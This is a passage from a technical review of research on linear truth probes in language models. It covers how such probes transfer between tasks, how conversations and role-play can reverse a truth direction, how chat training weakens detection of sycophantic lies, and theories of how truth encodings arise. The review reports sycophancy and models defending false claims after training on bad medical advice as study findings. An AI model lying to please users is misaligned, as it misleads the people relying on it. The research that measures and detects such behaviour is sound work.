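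Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. The gap was wider in some simulations. Low ordinary cosines, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction* and Azizian and colleagues' work, therefore can't establish that two tasks have separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues also measured failed transfers directly, and those results don't depend on the cosines.

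The 98% figure is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test activations. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores closely follow it must be accurate too. The measure corrects a misleading comparison, but it nearly restates the transfer result and does not explain its cause.

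### Removing directions one at a time

To find specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones first. They trained a probe on all domains, took its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1), and deleted that component from every activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its direction, and repeated the process. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% for logical statements to 100% for lies about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally, they trained a separate probe on each domain.

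Most of these last probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. The poor transfer follows from the procedure, which keeps deleting shared directions until little transferable information is left. It is more informative that accurate directions remained at all, though they may not encode truth. A language model wrote most of the statements and their false versions, and as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, subtle wording cues may reveal which statements are true.

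In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth from the activations and retrained the probes for the other types. They used LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while making one property impossible for a linear probe to recover. The retrained probes remained perfect on their own types, but they no longer transferred to some of the other types, while still transferring to others. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the shared structure to directions common to three to six types, and less to directions shared by all types or limited to one.

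### The effect of chat training

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights.

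Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. It also shows that further training, after a model has learned from text, can make a truth direction less effective at separating true statements from the kind of lie that a user would most want to detect.

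### Which directions the model uses

The steering experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* returns to Levinstein and Herrmann's question of use. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They added a scaled copy of each direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the change in

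$$\log P(\text{right answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer}).$$

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, mostly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more probable but raised the wrong one more. When the model was already very confident in the right answer, the effects grew to about +0.10 and −0.11.

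If the model itself used a general direction to distinguish true from false, pushing along that direction should have favoured right answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that this sum can be used for classification while only the specific directions affect what the model writes. Joint training could not exclude this possibility, which is the most serious evidence against treating a widely accurate truth probe as the model's own standard of truth.

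The experiment is still narrow. A change of 0.05 raises the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5%, which rarely changes an answer, and such small effects make it important to compare against random directions of the same length. The test also favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual data like the test questions. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the scores even more than the general one.

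Marks and Tegmark obtained far larger effects when they steered LLaMA-2-13B along directions derived from statements about cities, nearly reversing its verdicts on Spanish translations. Their model had to judge a statement already in the prompt, whereas Ying and colleagues' model had to recall an answer. A general direction could affect how a model judges statements without affecting what it recalls. Steering the same model along the same directions in both tasks would test this.

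## How context and the definition of truth move the boundary

Every earlier token in a conversation can affect a sentence's activation, so the same sentence can fall on different sides of a probe's boundary depending on what came before it. The boundary also depends on which statements researchers label as true. That choice isn't always obvious, because some statements, such as those about invented cities, are neither true nor false.

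### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through several conversations with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. In the final sets, "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

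They put each question to Gemma with both possible answers already filled in and saved the activation at the answer token. Gemma did not have to choose, so they could see how it represented the right answer and the wrong one. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of a set of general questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and measured how well it separated the two answers with a margin score:

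$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 later in the conversation, it subtracts 3. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. A positive margin means that right answers lie further along the direction than wrong ones on average, but the right answers may still lie on the "false" side of the boundary.

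The simplest test used a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. The margin for new general questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on such questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B.

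Opposite day doesn't change whether sound travels through a vacuum, so the direction was not tracking facts alone. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that it tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. So they retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, labeled according to the real facts. This cancels out the misleading feature, here the expected answer, as adding negated statements does when training a truth probe.

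### Conversations that reverse the answers

The retrained probe still failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two finished conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about its topic but had changed little for general facts. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

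| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model, such as whether it is a language model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because people disagree about the right answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). General facts appeared stable partly because the layer was chosen for how well the probe handled general questions, including in these same conversations. But the results came in the same order at every layer where the probe worked.

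Several variations help to show what causes the reversal:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed much as it had with the borrowed text.
- In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each part.
- After a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
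- One more exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies, brought the margin part of the way back.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. CCS, the method that needs no labels, was less reliable still. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

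A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether "yes" is correct. With no conversation, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, though after the consciousness conversation the push still favoured "yes". Tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed the reversal. The experiment doesn't establish that Gemma uses the direction from the margin tests, which comes from a different token.

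### Belief, role or something else

The reversals could mean that Gemma's beliefs changed, that it represents what is true for the role it is playing, or that the probe never measured truth.

A change of belief does not explain the scripted argument well, because the margin swung each time the speaker changed, although nobody had supplied new facts. The weak effect of the stories also suggests that the model must appear to have made the unusual claims, not just read them. For these reasons, Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-playing explanation.

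*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested the effect of personas by training Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures. It scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The trained model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but false statements that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale. When the researchers wrote such a claim as the model's own answer and then challenged it, the model defended the claim 14% of the time.

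Other kinds of training had larger effects. After training on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, the probe's scores for false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. That model defended false claims 56% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.12, but the model defended them 62% of the time. So the probe does not simply track what a model will say, though it is not a precise measure of commitment either.

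These results are hard to reconcile with Gemma's. Prompting Llama to play a character also barely changed its truth scores, whereas a conversation reversed Gemma's. The Llama probe was applied to statements in the user's message, and the Gemma probe to the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama results changed little when the statements were moved to the model's side of the conversation. The studies also used different models, probes and prompts, and running both tests on one model would narrow down the cause.

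*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides the best evidence that some probes never measured truth. Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a question was right, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied. When the user only repeated the question and the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. The score therefore tracked the answer the model kept, whether it was true or false. In four of the other models tested, this pattern did not hold for questions left out of the probe's training.

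Gemma's retrained probe passed the opposite-day test, so it doesn't follow every change in the expected answer. But it could be tracking either what is true for the role or which answer fits the conversation, since both predict the same result in all of the later conversations. A character who believes one thing and says another would distinguish them. If Gemma played a dishonest guru who privately thinks chakras are nonsense, a direction for the role's truth should match the guru's private opinion, while a direction for fitting answers should match what the guru says.

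### Adding one premise

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) changes a single premise in the prompt, whereas a long conversation changes many things at once. Its example pairs the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December" with the premise that December is in winter in New York. The prompt calls the premise either correct or incorrect, and a probe then gives the probability that the statement is true.

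They distinguish three things the probe might be measuring. A *prior* belief does not depend on the premise. A *conditional* belief treats what the prompt says as true, so affirming the premise should raise the probability of a statement that follows from it, and denying the premise should not. A *marginal* belief depends on the model's own belief about the premise, so whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise should make no difference.

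The table gives average probabilities from logistic regression probes at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B for statements based on school science questions. With no premise, the average across both kinds of statement is about 0.50.

| Probe's training data | Relation of statement to premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements alone | Follows from it | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Statements alone | Contradicts it | 0.25 | 0.39 |
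| Statements after premises | Follows from it | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Statements after premises | Contradicts it | 0.11 | 0.41 |

Even a probe trained on isolated statements responds to premises, so it doesn't measure a prior belief. The large gap between affirmed and denied premises also rules out a purely marginal belief. The results most closely match a conditional belief, but not perfectly.

The probes also respond to premises that should not matter. If $p(h)$ is the probability of the statement alone, $p(h; q^+)$ its probability after the affirmed premise and $p(h; q')$ its probability after an unrelated one, the error score is

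$$E_2 = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q^+) - p(h)|}.$$

A score of 0 means the unrelated premise had no effect, and a score of 1 means it moved the probability as far as the relevant premise did. The probe trained on statements alone averaged 0.85. Replacing the premise's letters with random ones gave a similar score, 0.89. Training with premises lowered the two scores to 0.56 and 0.43, respectively. The score doesn't reflect the direction of the change, so random variation counts as error. The score is also inflated wherever the relevant premise has little effect.

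Schouten and colleagues also changed the premise's activations directly, moving an affirmed premise in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the truth direction. This lowered the probability of statements that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of statements that contradicted it. The direction therefore carries information from one sentence to the next inside the model, which a mere correlate of truth would probably not do. However, they measured these probabilities along the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's written answers would change.

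They conclude that it would be misleading to call the probes' output the model's beliefs, because irrelevant text affects the output too much. The fault could lie in the probes or in the model. Several kinds of probe made similar errors, so a flaw in any one method is a less likely explanation.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context turns the truth direction. They told four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

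These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. For any one statement, the two responses also differ in whether the model supports or refutes it. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors without changing the angle between them, so the angle may mostly measure how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

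In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues left the activations alone and changed the definition of truth. Their data include true and false statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings, together with two kinds that they label "neither":

- Fictional statements come from existing stories, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."
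- Synthetic statements use invented names that the models have probably never seen, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

Researchers trained a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, including a set of random vectors. They then moved one group, such as the synthetic statements, into the "true" class, retrained the probe and compared the two boundaries. Across sixteen models, relabelling the synthetic statements changed 4.8% of the probe's classifications for cities, 12.2% for medical treatments and 40.6% for word meanings. Relabelling the fictional statements changed about 1% of the classifications for cities and treatments, and less than 10% for word meanings.

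The groups' positions help explain the difference. The table gives each group's average distance from the true statements, measured by how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other set.

| Group | Cities | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Random vectors | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Fictional | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

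A boundary has to turn further to take in a nearby group than a distant one. Suppose true statements centre on $(1, 0)$, false ones on $(-1, 0)$, the fictional group on $(0, 10)$ and the synthetic group on $(0, 0.5)$, and the boundary passes through the origin. A probe with weights $(1, k)$ scores the true centre 1 and the false centre −1 whatever $k$ is. Suppose also that a group must score 1 if it counts as true and −1 if it does not. Relabelling the fictional group as true then changes $k$ from −0.1 to 0.1, which turns the boundary by about 11 degrees. Relabelling the synthetic group as true changes $k$ from −2 to 2, which turns it by about 127 degrees. The score of a true statement at $(1, -0.6)$ falls from 1.06 to 0.94 in the fictional case, so it keeps its label. In the synthetic case its score falls from 2.2 to −0.2, so the probe now labels it not true.

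Dies and colleagues attribute the positions to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears many times in the stories a model is trained on, so the model can represent statements about it as fiction. Norminsk never appears in the training data, and a sentence about it looks just like a statement of fact, so its activation ends up near those of real facts. But familiarity can't explain why the boundary stays still, because relabelling the random vectors, which are not familiar at all, also changed few verdicts. If familiarity matters, it is probably because it places fiction far from fact. The number of statements may matter too. The data contain 1,752 synthetic statements about cities and only 700 fictional statements, so the synthetic group has more influence on the boundary.

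Much of the instability for word meanings may arise because the boundary was weak to begin with. True and false definitions lie very close together, and the original probe rejected about 30% of the true definitions, compared with 6% of the true statements about cities.

A later version of the study, with 21 models, also tested the models' own answers. It placed 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a true one and asked whether the last statement was true, false or neither. Models often stopped answering "true" for more than half of the statements they had previously called true, and synthetic statements generally had a larger effect than fictional ones. Some of these changes may have little to do with truth, since a prompt full of invented words could make "neither" a more likely answer to anything that follows.

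## Why training would separate true statements from false ones

The separation between true and false statements comes from training, even though the training text isn't labeled as true or false and the model is only rewarded for predicting the next token. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy of the model with random weights.

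A theory of how training separates true statements from false ones can be tested in ways that a probe score can't. It may predict when in training the separation should appear, or how false text should affect the model's next answer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) develops such a theory for a one-layer transformer.

### True statements near other true statements

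The theory assumes that true statements in text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to contain another false claim. A model that detects the first error can better predict the rest of the page.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had similarly suggested, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that models learn to recognise groups of truthful sources by shared features, such as a formal style. To test this, they trained small transformers on equations from imaginary sources, some of which usually misinterpreted the operators. When some sources were reliable about every operator, probes were better at predicting whether a model would answer truthfully than when each source was reliable about different operators. Ravfogel and colleagues removed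 cues of style and source, so their true and false texts differ only in whether the facts are right.

They checked their assumption on about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked each event as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened. Only 2.1% of the mentions were marked as not having happened, but two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. This only weakly supports the assumption, because the labels record whether an event happened, not whether the sentence mentioning it is true. For example, "The minister did not resign" mentions an event that did not happen, but the sentence may be true.

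### What the model gains

Each training example in the toy world has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the researchers pick both at random from the list of all attributes.

Suppose there are 100 attributes and $\rho$ is 0.8. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't use the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.802, which is 0.8 plus the small chance that a random pick is right. It should give each of the others 0.002. A model that could distinguish true text from random text would give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in true text and every attribute 0.01 in random text. The loss on a token, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave it.

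| Model | Average loss in true text | Average loss in random text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first pair | 0.32 | 8.88 | 2.03 |
| Can tell which kind of text it is | 0 | 6.64 | 1.33 |

The difference is 0.70 bits. A real model would gain slightly less, about 0.68 bits, because it has to judge from the first pair, which is occasionally right by luck. As the number of attributes grows, the ideal gain approaches

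$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is largest, at 1 bit, when half the text is true. It is only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the value in most of their experiments, and zero if all the text is true.

### How the weights compare a claim with a memory

In the simplest version of the model, attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far, and every token has its own fixed axis. Training changes only one matrix, $W$, which determines what each token contributes to the average. The model divides the resulting vector by its length (normalisation) and uses the result to score each possible next token.

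Let $e_x$ be the axis that marks subject $x$ and $u_y$ the axis that raises the score of attribute $y$. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which $y$ belongs. Leaving out position markers and taking matching coefficients as equal, the trained matrix does the following:

$$W e_x = -\alpha\, e_x + \beta\, u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta\, u_y .$$

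"France" therefore raises the score for Paris and subtracts the marker for France, while "Paris" raises the score for France and subtracts the marker for Paris. These contributions cancel after "France Paris", but after "France Rome" four terms remain, for France, Paris, Italy and Rome, so the vector is longer.

True and false pairs can differ in length without being separable along any one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no hyperplane can separate them before normalisation. Each vector is the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute, so "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same midpoint as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". The true pairs are like two opposite corners of a square, and the false pairs are like the other two.

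Normalisation makes true and false pairs separable. Suppose the leftover terms, the marker for the current token and the marker for its position each have size 1. The vector's length is then $\sqrt{2}$ after a true pair and $\sqrt{6}$ after a false one. Dividing by the length shrinks the position marker to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.41 after a false one, so a cut-off between these values separates true from false perfectly.

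The same step changes the model's next prediction. When the model reaches "Japan", the vector contains a score for Tokyo. After a true pair the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length leaves a higher score, and the model assigns Tokyo a higher probability. After "France Rome", the score for Tokyo is lower and only equals the leftover score for Paris.

The position axis used in the proof has no effect on the output, which depends only on the scores for possible next tokens. So even here, a truth probe can be perfectly accurate using a direction the model does not use, although the model does use the difference in length that creates it.

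### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of the model, including attention and the token vectors, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$. Within 1,000 batches of training data, the model had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute almost all the probability, even after a false pair. A linear probe could not yet distinguish true from false text. It abruptly became able to do so after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the model began to assign less probability to the memorised answer after a false pair.

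This order makes sense, since a model can't detect that "France Rome" is wrong before it has learned that "France" goes with "Paris". The separation appeared later when a larger share of the text was true, but it still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$. When all the text was true, it appeared only in the simplest version of the model, where attention is fixed. On such text, a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair, which doesn't help it predict anything.

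The same two phases occurred in small transformers with a more standard design, trained on English sentences about facts such as the field a person works in. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of these models on a single kind of fact and did not test transfer to others. Their theory therefore explains how a model could separate true from false within one kind of statement, but not why a direction found on number comparisons would also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

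### Checks in pretrained models

The theory predicts that false text lowers the probability a model gives to the next correct answer, even when that answer is about a different subject. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Steering along the mass-mean direction in layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

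Models' simpler tendency to repeat text from the prompt could also affect this test. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that models assign a higher probability to a sentence that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is false. The false sentences could therefore make a model more likely to answer with the languages they name instead of the right one. However, the true sentences name languages too, so copying alone should not produce such a large difference between the two kinds of sentence.

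To study the two phases, Ravfogel and colleagues used copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. They placed either true or false statements before a final statement. The table shows some of their results.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false text (entropy) | Probe for true or false context (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
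| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The model's uncertainty after false text kept growing after its recall of facts had begun to level off, as the theory predicts. But the phases overlap much more than in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The probe scores are also noisy. Before any training, the AUROC was 0.38, well below chance.

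In Pythia, the separation develops gradually across many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. Real models thus share some of the predicted behaviour but probably produce it by a different mechanism.

### Why concepts would lie along straight directions

Other researchers have theories about why training would place any concept along a consistent direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines the next word, and that each combination of concepts has its own word. In this setup, the text so far fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the others open.

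A language model scores a possible next word by multiplying a vector for the context, $f$, with a vector for the word, $g$. It follows that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{king})}{P(\text{queen})} = f \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

Suppose the odds of a male word against a female one are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The formula then gives the same value for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen" in all these contexts, so the two difference vectors agree in every direction the context vectors span.

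Equal odds are a strict condition, so Jiang and colleagues also give an argument based on training. When the context settles the gender, the model has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero. This amounts to a classification problem, and gradient descent, the standard training method, solves it by moving towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest gap. That direction is the same for both pairs of words. The proof covers only this part of the training objective. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, however, the predicted alignment between context and word vectors was only partial.

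Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs apply only to the model's last layer, while researchers usually find truth directions in the middle layers. The theory also fits truth poorly, because few pairs of words differ only in truth the way "king" and "queen" differ only in gender.

A straight direction might also be an accident of one trained model, since two models can assign the same next-token probabilities while having different internal vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models that share the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

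*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) calculates how a concept's direction changes during training. The paper measures the direction in two contexts, such as the difference between the activations for squares and circles among red shapes and among blue ones, and tracks the cosine between the two directions. Its exact solution is for a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps. The solution assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current activations and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept.

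The result depends on how much of the concept's effect reverses with the context. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the reversing part divided by the strength of the constant part, with $\nu_x$ for the network's inputs and $\nu_y$ for the outputs it should learn. After long training, the cosine is

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}} .$$

If $\nu_x = 4$, the two directions in the inputs are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.6. If the desired outputs are much more consistent, with $\nu_y = 1/16$, training raises the cosine to 0.33. The cosine reaches 1 if either the inputs or the outputs have no reversing part.

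The reversing part in Yang and colleagues' theory has the same form as the direction that flips between affirmative and negated statements, although they do not study truth. They also derive that, in deeper networks without nonlinear steps, the cosine moves steadily across the layers from its input value to its final value. A cosine that starts negative and ends positive would match the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. The resemblance is suggestive, but the theory assumes that the inputs already contain the concept, whereas a language model must recall a fact before it can represent whether a statement about it is true.

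The theory also predicts that nonlinear steps weaken this alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B on 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Removing a nonlinear step improved the alignment for all 18 and raised the accuracy of transferred probes by about one percentage point on average.

### Truth or consistency

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If most of the training text named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat "Canberra" as the error. The model learns to detect whether text agrees with the associations it has memorised, which separates true statements from false ones only to the extent that the training text is accurate.

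False text in the toy world is also random, while real falsehoods are often consistent with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would give it 50%. When the errors for each type of problem all followed one false rule, the share was 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solution.

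Models sometimes favor the correct answer even when the errors in their training text are consistent. With another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, they preferred the correct solution 56% of the time. Krestnikov measured the models' preferences between answers, not their activations, so the results do not show whether a model trained on such text would form a truth direction.

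Random errors also limit what the toy model can predict about conversations. After false text, it becomes less sure of the right answer but doesn't favour a particular wrong one, whereas Gemma did after the conversation about chakras. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models are closer to Gemma's case, because their unreliable sources usually followed a fixed wrong rule. Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from these models' activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, whichever source the equation came from. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models compute both answers and then select the one that fits the source.

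## Regions where the model's output barely changes

A stable region is a part of activation space where moving an activation barely changes the model's output. Its borders lie wherever the output changes abruptly, so finding it requires neither labels nor pairs of opposite answers. Most truth probes are trained on labels that researchers have chosen, and CCS, which uses no labels, still needs such pairs. Finding a stable region doesn't show whether it corresponds to a meaning.

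### Moving from one activation to another

Janiak and colleagues look for borders on the straight line between two real activations. They take two prompts, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and save the activation at the last token of each after the model's first layer. Call these activations $A$ and $B$. They then run the model on $p_A$ repeatedly, each time replacing $A$ with a blend, $A + \alpha(B - A)$, and letting the remaining layers compute the rest. The blend is $A$ when $\alpha = 0$ and $B$ when $\alpha = 1$, and they try 50 evenly spaced values. If $F_{p_A}(X)$ is the residual-stream vector after the last layer when $X$ takes the place of $A$, the change in output is

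$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F_{p_A}(A) - F_{p_A}(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert .$$

Janiak and colleagues tested this blend in Qwen2-0.5B with the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The distance $d$ stays near zero at first (a plateau), rises sharply over a short part of the path, and then stays near its final value (a second plateau). If the output changed in proportion to the blend, $d$ would rise in a straight line. The model's top prediction is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in". The difference between the scores of these two predictions follows a similar curve, so the jump in $d$ reflects a change in what the model predicts.

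| Shared beginning | Last token in A and B | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| "The house at the end of the street was" | very / in | Two plateaus and a jump |
| "He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he" | was / had | Two plateaus and a jump |
| "And then she picked up the phone to call" | her / him | Two plateaus and a jump |
| "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" | mist / dust | Nearly straight |
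| "In the quiet library, students flipped through pages" | of / in | Nearly straight |
| "The hiker reached the peak and admired the" | breathtaking / spectacular | Nearly straight |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two members of a pair lie in different stable regions if their curve has a jump, and in the same region if it is nearly straight.

### Larger models and longer training

They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and tested five models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. To compare curves, they divided each by its final value, $d(1)$, and measured its steepest slope. A straight line would have a slope of 1 throughout. In both families, the typical curve was steeper in larger models.

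The curves also sharpened during training. They were nearly straight in OLMo models with random weights, which is an advantage over probes, since probes can score well even on a random network. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model than in the larger one. In OLMo-7B, maps of a flat slice through three activations also show a smooth gradient of outputs turning into blocks with sharp borders during training. Some of the maps suggest that existing regions split as training continues.

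Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every method. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. This study rotated activations towards chosen directions instead of moving them in a straight line to another activation.

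### Plateaus around real activations

The interpolation test grew out of an experiment on GPT-2 small. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. When they started from an activation from real text, the model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from random points. Plateaus therefore occur around the activations that text produces, not throughout activation space.

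In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build artificial activations that behave like real ones. They combined directions from a sparse autoencoder, matching how often each direction is active and the angles between them. When they moved a real activation towards an artificial one, the output changed most steeply after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 steps towards another real activation and 52 towards a random point. But the plateaus around artificial activations, where the output barely changes, were weaker than those around real activations, so a plateau depends on something that this method leaves out.

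Heimersheim and Mendel had expected plateaus because, in theory, a model that stores more features than it has dimensions gets interference between them and needs to suppress this noise before it builds up over many layers. A reader commented under their report that plateaus could have a simpler explanation. If a model behaves correctly on ordinary text, and the correct output doesn't depend on tiny variations in the input, its output should be stable around real activations whether or not it stores extra features. Heimersheim replied that the model still needs some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind in the theory.

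Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction. A model that corrects errors should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of two. Suppose a push leaves the plateau at size $r_1$ along one direction and $r_2$ along another. They fitted the border for mixtures with

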